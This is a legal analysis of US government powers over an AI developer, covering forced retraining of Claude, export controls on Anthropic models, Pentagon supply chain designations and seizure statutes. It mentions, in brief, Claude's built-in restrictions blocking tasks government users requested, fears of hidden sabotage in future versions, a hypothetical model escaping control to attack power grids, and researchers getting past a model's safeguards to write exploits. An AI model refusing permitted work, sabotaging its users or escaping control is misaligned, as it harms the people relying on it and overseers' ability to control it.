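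Lawyers are unsure whether the government could force Anthropic to change its limits on how the Pentagon uses Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably supports the government's case. That seems right if a court reads "conditions" literally, but in the wartime examples officials were rationing scarce supplies. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude but disagreed with the Pentagon about how it could be used. A court could reasonably decide that a power to distribute scarce goods doesn't include a power to rewrite a supplier's ethical limits. It could rule either way, and the government's chances would be better in a real military emergency than in a contract dispute.

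#### A retrained model

The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer resists the forbidden uses. The government has one good textual argument for this demand. The act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining that way.

Anthropic would answer that a retrained model is a new product, and that it can refuse under section 700.13 because it doesn't perform such a service. Commerce could again override the refusal. Anthropic would then argue that the act doesn't clearly let the president commission new products, and it could cite the major questions doctrine. The act plainly authorizes some economic compulsion, so the doctrine isn't a complete defense.

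The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their existing powers. In one of the cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, concluding that the government was asking the court for "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

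The government would have a stronger legal position against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president power to compel companies and the All Writs Act does not. But both demands would make engineers build something that undoes a protection their company designed on purpose, and Rozenshtein expects that courts may resist this even when the government relies on an express statutory power.

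Anthropic could also object that forced retraining is compelled speech. It could argue that a developer makes editorial choices when it decides what its model will and won't help with, and that an order to reverse those choices forces the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

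The compelled-speech objection looks weaker when the customer is the military. If only Pentagon staff use the retrained model, nobody is likely to mistake its outputs for Anthropic's opinions, and the government can argue that it is buying a tool. Anthropic's better argument may be that forcing its staff to write the training material and choose the model's values is itself compelled speech, whoever reads the outputs. No court has settled whether training a model is speech.

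Anthropic would probably get at least a temporary order against forced retraining, mainly because its statutory argument is good enough to justify a pause and the harm would be hard to undo. Even if the government won, it would depend on researchers who were free to resign, and it might have trouble telling whether a reluctant team had done its best.

### Weights and an international body

If a joint international project wanted a model's weights and not just access to the model, the US government could try to get them through a rated order or an allocation, but neither is well suited to this.

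A closed developer such as Anthropic could object to a rated order for copies of its model weights on the grounds that it doesn't supply them and holds them only for its own use. If it had sold copies in the past two years, the own-use exemption wouldn't apply to an order for up to the number sold. Commerce could override both objections, and the dispute would again depend on whether Title I covers products outside a company's normal business.

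An allocation order must give specific start and end dates for each action it requires, according to the eCFR. This suits a data centre, which can serve the government for six months and then return to other customers, but not weights that officials copy and keep. A permanent handover would closely resemble the requisition power that Congress let lapse, and a court would probably be suspicious of it. The government would do better to ask the lab to run the model inside a secure government facility for a fixed period while keeping control of the weights, since this is closer to a service.

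Title I is probably more useful to a joint project for obtaining computing power. Cloud companies already sell it, so the government can demand priority without asking for a new product. The government could also try to allocate capacity in American data centres, although the president might have to make the scarcity findings for the civilian market to control broadly who gets chips.

Any order must promote "national defense", which the act defines broadly. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. It also covers military or critical infrastructure assistance to "any foreign nation". Biden used the act's funding powers to support munitions and minerals producers in response to Russia's war in Ukraine.

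The government could therefore easily justify an order to supply AI to an allied military. It would have more trouble justifying an order to work for an international research body, because the body isn't a foreign nation and general AI research isn't obviously military or infrastructure assistance. The government could argue that it is helping the member nations through the body, or that preventing a dangerous AI race is a matter of homeland security.

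The government's argument might succeed, because the Defense Production Act leaves a lot to the president's judgment and courts defer on defence. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported that Trump made a broad finding in June 2026 that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", though the finding concerned munitions and supply chains. The argument would be strongest for a defensive project among military allies, with an American agency placing the orders. It would be weakest for a civilian project that included rivals such as China, because officials would have to explain how giving a rival access to American AI promotes American defence.

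### Whether the act will last

Most of these powers could expire within days. In December 2025 Congress extended the act only to 30 September 2026. The Senate's text for a stopgap funding law moved that date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Both chambers passed the stopgap by large majorities, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

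On 7 December, Congress still had not agreed on what would follow. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a Senate plan for a large package that could fund the government into early 2027 and include the annual defence bill. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. A week earlier, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a senator who expected another stopgap until February or March.

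Stopgap and defence bills have extended the act before, so another short extension seems more likely than a long lapse. But the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the section on voluntary agreements would stay in force because it has no expiry date, but the president would lose the ordinary power to issue new priority and allocation orders. That makes Title I a poor basis for a project meant to run for many years.

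The main renewal bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by August the Senate had no companion bill. In June, two Republicans on the House committee tried to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding the whole renewal bill, and Hill (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an extension to 2031.

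H.R. 7688 would let the president use Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under that rule, Hegseth could not have relied on a contract dispute alone. But the restriction may be weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies and could declare one about AI in order to compel a lab. The lab could then challenge the declaration as well as the order.

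The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and several other fields affect national defence, but would give it no power over labs. The bill's limit on share purchases matters more for a takeover. The government has already used the act's funding title to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company. The bill would forbid purchases under the act that left the government with 15% or more of a company's equity, so officials couldn't use the act to buy control of a lab.

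Liccardo's amendment would have gone further by barring agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to supply high-risk technology for uses that could harm US citizens. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16. Warren Davidson, a Republican, said that Congress hadn't worked out what to do about AI and shouldn't force an answer into this bill. The committee's chairman, French Hill, also opposed the amendment and said that the act "should be trying to manage scarcity". His remark has little legal force, but it gives some support to Anthropic's side of the argument about usage limits, since Claude was not in short supply.

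## Can the US government stop an AI developer or shut it out?

The US government can stop buying from an AI developer, and in June 2026 it showed that it could also force a developer's best models off the market within hours. It did both to Anthropic. The government gained no property, but these events show how a developer and the courts respond when officials try to coerce the company.

### The export control order

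On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

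The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce could include those employees because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

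Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the result to a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

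Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government access to frontier models before release and dedicated computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

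### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

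Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the second rule concerns particular countries, and Commerce used it to restrict foreigners from every country.

A more basic objection is that ordinary users never receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in a 2016 rule the bureau said potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export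 controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted Commerce already had the power.

The government could reply that remote access gives away more than it seems to, because a foreign lab can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that a skilled engineer can also laboriously work back from an ordinary program's machine-readable code to its source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes machine-readable code. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a hacking tool. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but Commerce restricted the models as a whole.

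A court would probably have found that Commerce lacked authority to cut off ordinary foreign users, though this is uncertain because judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The government would have a stronger legal case if it applied export controls only to the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export law. Controls on weights would hardly affect customers, but they could prevent foreign researchers from accessing the models they work on.

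Export law also doesn't clearly let the government stop American staff from training a model inside the United States, so it would be a poor way to enforce a treaty that bans large training runs. The worldwide shutdown happened only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, and a lab that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving its American customers.

Anthropic negotiated with Commerce, and one of its customers sued. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the customer, Legion, as an American legal technology firm with developers in Canada. Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to annul the order and forbid its enforcement. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that Commerce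 had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the case. The government can argue that there is nothing left to decide, but Legion can point out that Lutnick kept the option of issuing such an order again.

### The two supply chain designations

The order came while Anthropic was already in court over its refusal to lift Claude's usage limits for the Pentagon. On 27 February, about an hour after Trump told federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws:

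- Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, has a similar list that ends with "otherwise manipulate".

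Congress requires companies to bring challenges under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in that court over section 4713 and one in a California federal court over its other claims.

The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against all the government actions before her, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the legal publisher Chambers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI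 during a war.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, a month before the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The courts disagreed about the facts, the government's motives and the meaning of "supply chain risk".

#### What counts as a supply chain risk

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required, such as explaining to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered.

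The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, held that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. According to CCIA, they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so Anthropic's reasons didn't matter. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is automatically a risk if it is willing and able to enforce usage limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

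The 2018 wording is somewhat broader, which explains part of the disagreement. But Henderson's reading seems better, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and courts usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

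#### Whether Anthropic was dangerous

Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might hide changes in a future version. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer said that the military can take a rifle apart to inspect it but can't do the same with an AI model, so it has to trust the supplier (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, live coverage). Lin replied in her ruling that this is true of any AI supplier, and that the government had no specific reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

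The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. The court observed that they had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had discounted one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

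Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to call the company a security threat.

#### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech, even with measures it could lawfully take for other reasons. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

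Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the official who wrote the Pentagon memo justifying the designation complained in it of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic to say that a deal was "very close". Claude's usage limits had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance. The D.C. Circuit, however, concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

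These conclusions are hard to reconcile, but the courts were judging different actions. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in any statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The courts also disagreed about due process. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit thought that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough.

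It is legally much easier for a government to simply stop buying from a developer. Lin said that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Officials would probably win in court if they limited themselves to their own purchases, gave a contractual reason and avoided angry posts.

#### What happens next

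On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the military and its contractors can't use Claude in the systems the exclusion covers, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

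### Voluntary access before release

Trump set up the voluntary channel for 30-day access to unreleased models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, ten days before the export order. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

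Critics call the system licensing in practice because of how the government has treated companies since. Spencer Fane argues that sudden directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Conner notes that because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell which models it covers or who has access to it.

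The critics are right that the voluntary system works like a licence, though no lab is legally required to take part. Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days, which gives other labs a strong reason to cooperate. The system may also be harder to challenge than a real licence. A court can review an agency's refusal to grant a licence, but a lab that delays a release because officials asked it to may have no decision to appeal.

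### Whether pressure could produce a takeover by agreement

A government that couldn't lawfully seize a developer might try to pressure its owners to sell. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 gives mixed evidence about whether this would work. The company fought the Pentagon even though it estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried, and one partner switched to a rival model for a government contract. But Anthropic settled the export dispute in 18 days.

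The most likely explanation is that Anthropic could survive losing government customers, whereas a ban on its best models threatens the whole business. But Anthropic didn't concede much that it opposed, since Amodei had proposed earlier in June that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up ownership.

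A longer ban could be more effective. If Anthropic couldn't sell its models, it would still have to pay for the computing it had committed to buy, and its investors might prefer a government buyout to bankruptcy. But the government would also suffer. Rozenshtein pointed out in June that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the entire American AI industry. Cloud companies would risk losing one of their largest customers, and more businesses might sue as Legion did. Officials would more likely settle for less, such as a golden share (a small stake with special rights, such as a veto or a board seat) or regular access to the weights.

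If the owners agreed to a takeover, they might later try to undo it. American contract law generally lets a party cancel an agreement if a wrongful threat left it no reasonable alternative. Hard bargaining isn't enough, and a threat to use a lawful power usually isn't wrongful unless the government makes it in bad faith. The case would therefore depend largely on whether the government had the power it threatened to use. Owners who sold because the Pentagon threatened to stop buying would have a weak claim. They would have a stronger claim if Commerce had threatened another worldwide ban, since its authority for the first ban was doubtful.

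The government would answer that the owners could have gone to court instead of signing. Anthropic's experience supports both sides. It won an injunction in California 17 days after it sued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and in June Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The First Amendment could provide a second argument. Lin thought the evidence plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public, and she treated this as further evidence of retaliation. She also cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. A developer that gave in after public attacks on its views could use this reasoning much more easily than one that officials had pressed privately over a real security flaw.

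Any challenge would have to come quickly, because courts can treat a party that keeps the benefits of a deal as having accepted it. The company would be unlikely to sue once the government had chosen its directors, so former shareholders would have to. They would need to show that the threat had coerced them as well as the company.

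## Can a US president seize an AI developer without a new law?

A US president who seized an AI developer on constitutional authority alone would probably lose in court. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1952, after President Truman took over the steel industry. A president acting under a statute would be in a much stronger position. A few old laws still let the government take possession of factories and communications facilities, but they apply poorly to AI developers, and none of them transfers ownership.

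### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, American steel companies and their workers couldn't agree on new contracts. Federal mediation failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

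The order, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), requisitioned the use of the mills but did not nationalize them. The companies' presidents became operating managers for the United States. The companies could keep paying dividends, and Sawyer had to return the mills once defence no longer required government control. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

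Truman could have used at least three statutes instead:

- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act let him place compulsory orders for military goods and seize plants that refused them.
- The requisition title of the Defense Production Act, which has since lapsed, let him condemn property for defence. The government told the Court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".
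- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him order the strikers back to work for 80 days. Congress had passed that law over his veto, and people saw it as anti-labour, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act. The House voted the idea down by more than three to one.

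The steel companies obeyed Truman's order under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The government therefore kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June. The ruling came 55 days after the seizure, which is very fast for a major constitutional case.

The government argued that the judge shouldn't have issued an injunction, because the steel companies could claim money later if the seizure was unlawful. The Court doubted that they could recover money for an unauthorized seizure, and thought the damage to a running business would be hard to measure. An AI lab could make both arguments, and its losses might be even harder to measure than a steel company's because they would include the loss of its weights' secrecy.

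The companies won six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He rejected the argument that a president can seize companies as commander in chief to prevent a strike, and called such seizures "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The other five justices in the majority each wrote a separate opinion, according to Annenberg Classroom, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote the dissent.

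### Where the seizure of a lab would fall

Judges today rely mostly on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges a seizure has a heavy burden of persuasion.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. This is a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
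3. The act conflicts with what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if Congress has no authority over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because, he wrote, Congress had passed laws on seizing private property and Truman had ignored them.

If a president ordered the seizure of a lab without citing a statute, government lawyers would probably argue that the order fell in the zone of twilight. Congress specifically refused to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes, but it has never voted on whether they may seize AI developers. The requisition title lapsed in 1953, but that is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a vote against the power would be.

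The lab would still have the better argument. Jackson's reasoning depended largely on the statutory routes that Truman could have taken, and section 18 is still in force. A president who seized a lab without meeting its conditions would be bypassing an available statute, as Truman did. Black's opinion would be even worse for the president, because it doesn't allow any seizure that Congress hasn't authorized.

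One opening the steel case leaves a president in a real AI emergency is a short seizure that ends automatically unless Congress approves it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who joined Black's opinion, declined to say what he would think of such a seizure. A president could seize a lab for two weeks and ask Congress for a law. Two weeks of government control is a modest intrusion for a steel mill, but it is long enough to copy a lab's weights, so a court that allowed a temporary seizure would have to forbid copying.

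The president's power to act without a statute may also depend on the kind of emergency. Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to use military force against the outside world, but not to settle "a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor". If a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking power grids, a court might well let the president act first and look for a statute later. But the power to stop the attack would not allow the president to keep the company afterwards or share its model with allies.

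### What presidents did in wartime

A president could also argue from past practice. This argument comes from *Youngstown*, and it holds that a long executive practice can become a "gloss" on the president's constitutional powers if Congress knew of it and did not oppose it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026) describes how the Trump administration used this argument to defend its removal of Venezuela's president. The administration would probably use it again if it seized a lab.

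Past plant seizures give a president little support. The government's chief precedent in 1952 was President Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in California in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War. Jackson was Roosevelt's attorney general at the time, but as a judge he refused to treat the seizure as a precedent. He said a judge shouldn't accept an advocate's claims as authority, even if the judge had been that advocate.

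Later in the war, Roosevelt could rely on statutes. When he ordered the War Department to take over a manufacturer in Owensboro, Kentucky, because of a labour disturbance, he cited section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, a forerunner of section 18. The order appears in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions between 1916 and 1952 when Congress specifically authorized seizures of production, transport, communications or storage facilities. Each time, Congress added limits, such as a defined emergency, a fixed period, or a requirement that the owner had first refused to supply the government.

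This suggests that presidents need a statute even in wartime. The seizures were also easier to carry out than seizing an AI lab would be. In 1941, 1944 and 1952, the government wanted to keep production going during a labour dispute, and in the steel case it left the managers in charge. A government that seized a lab would more likely be in a dispute with the lab's managers.

### The surviving seizure statutes

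Three laws still let the president take over certain private facilities. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 has separate rules for radio and wire facilities, so it has two rows in the table.

| Law | Trigger | What the government may take | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for military or nuclear "articles or materials" | Possession of its plant, mine or other facility | Fair and just rental |
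| 10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538 | War or imminent war, and the company refuses an order or a reasonable price | Possession of a plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies" | Fair and just rental |
| Section 706(c), Communications Act | The president proclaims a war, threat of war or other national emergency | Use or closure of radio stations and some devices suitable for navigation | Just compensation for use |
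| Section 706(d), Communications Act | The president proclaims a state or threat of war | Use or closure of wire communication facilities, until six months after the war or threat ends | Just compensation for use |

#### Section 18

Section 18, now in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*, is the most useful of these laws to a president in peacetime because it doesn't require a war or a declared emergency. It also removes one of the defences that a lab would have under the Defense Production Act. A company can't refuse an order because it doesn't sell the product if its facility makes the product or, in the president's judgment, could readily convert to making it.

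The government would have more trouble with the words "articles or materials". Congress added services to the Defense Production Act in 1991 but not to section 18, so an order for access to a model over the internet probably falls outside section 18. Officials could instead order a copy of the weights on a drive and call the drive an article. That argument isn't absurd, but a court might think the government wanted the information, not the drive.

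Congress must also have authorized procurement of the ordered item exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. A custom military model might qualify, but a model that the government wanted to contribute to a civilian international project would not.

For orders above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous congressional session, during which either house can block the order by resolution. The Supreme Court held a similar one-house veto in another law unconstitutional in 1983, so perhaps only the waiting period is enforceable. The wait would prevent a quick seizure based on a large order. But the limit applies to the price of the order, not to the value of what the government can seize. Officials could place a $20 million order for a military version of a model and, if the lab refused, immediately take over a facility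 worth billions. A court might see this as an evasion, even though it follows the wording of the law.

A data centre is a "facility" in the ordinary sense, but section 18 covers only facilities "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. If Anthropic refused, the government could take over Anthropic's offices but probably not the Amazon and Google data centres that run its models. To seize those, it would have to place separate orders with Amazon and Google, which might fill them rather than refuse.

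Section 18 allows seizure only when a company refuses or fails to deliver, so a lab could avoid it by delivering what the government orders. Managers who refuse also risk up to three years in prison. Section 18 is therefore more useful for obtaining a lab's products than for taking control of the lab.

#### The wartime plant power

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* covers "necessary supplies for the armed forces" as well as weapons, and has no $25 million limit or waiting period, but it applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. Congress re-enacted this power in 1993, extended it to every department head in 1994 and renumbered it in a 2021 law, so a lab couldn't easily dismiss it as obsolete.

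A lab could dispute whether there was a war, since Jackson noted that a state of war can exist without a formal declaration, but judges would probably defer to the president on that. Its stronger argument would be that it has no "plant" equipped "to manufacture" anything. Rozenshtein observed in Lawfare that the Defense Production Act's powers, designed for "steel mills and tank factories", are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. The wartime power is an even worse fit, because that act at least mentions services and facilities. The wartime power would suit an AI chip factory much better than a company that trains models.

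Both plant powers provide for rent, which implies that the owner keeps title and eventually gets the property back. Renting a plant doesn't give the government the right to give away what is inside, so even a lawful seizure under either statute would be a poor basis for handing model weights to an international body.

Neither statute mentions shares. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines the government taking only the two special shares that control Anthropic. He expects shareholders to argue that the president needed Congress's approval, or that the emergency wasn't serious enough. *Youngstown* supports the first argument, and the government couldn't use any of the plant statutes to rebut it.

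#### Section 706

Some commentators find section 706 alarming because the president can trigger part of it by proclaiming any national emergency. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the provision "rarely (if ever) invoked". Notes in the U.S. Code list an order of 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, on the use and control of radio stations, so LawAI's 2024 statement that nobody had used subsection (c) seems too strong. It is safer to say that no president has used the power on computers.

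Subsection (c) covers radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". LawAI points out that many modern computers technically meet this description, though some data centres might not because they send their data through optical fibre. LawAI thinks the president is unlikely to use the power for AI oversight and considers it unclear whether courts would accept such a use.

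Courts probably wouldn't read the words about navigation to cover every server with a wireless connection. Congress added those words in 1951 to control radio facilities that an enemy could use to navigate. The broader reading would let a president seize most of the country's computers by declaring an emergency of any kind, and courts are suspicious of claims to have found such sweeping power in an old law.

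The government would have a better argument under subsection (d), which covers facilities for "wire communication". A data centre that serves a model to customers sends and receives messages by cable, and using optical fibre wouldn't obviously exclude it. But this power requires at least a threat of war, and Congress can end it early by resolution. A court might also limit it to networks, in which case the president could cut a lab's connections but not take over its computers.

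The president decides what the government owes for using a facility, and an owner who disagrees gets 75% of that amount and has to sue for the rest. The section requires compensation for use or control but not for closure, so a president could close a facility without a statutory duty to pay, though the owner might still have a constitutional claim.

### Emergency economic powers

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law. LawAI reported in 2024 that IEEPA was the sole or primary statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976 under the National Emergencies Act. Presidents mainly use it for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign official's bank account.

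To use IEEPA, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. A dangerous model in California isn't obviously a foreign threat, but the risk of foreign spies stealing it could be. The Biden administration relied on an existing emergency about foreign cyberattacks when it planned to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

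The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* gives the president broad powers over property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it. The president can "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel", "nullify" or "prohibit" the use or transfer of such property, among other things.

#### Whether foreign investors are enough

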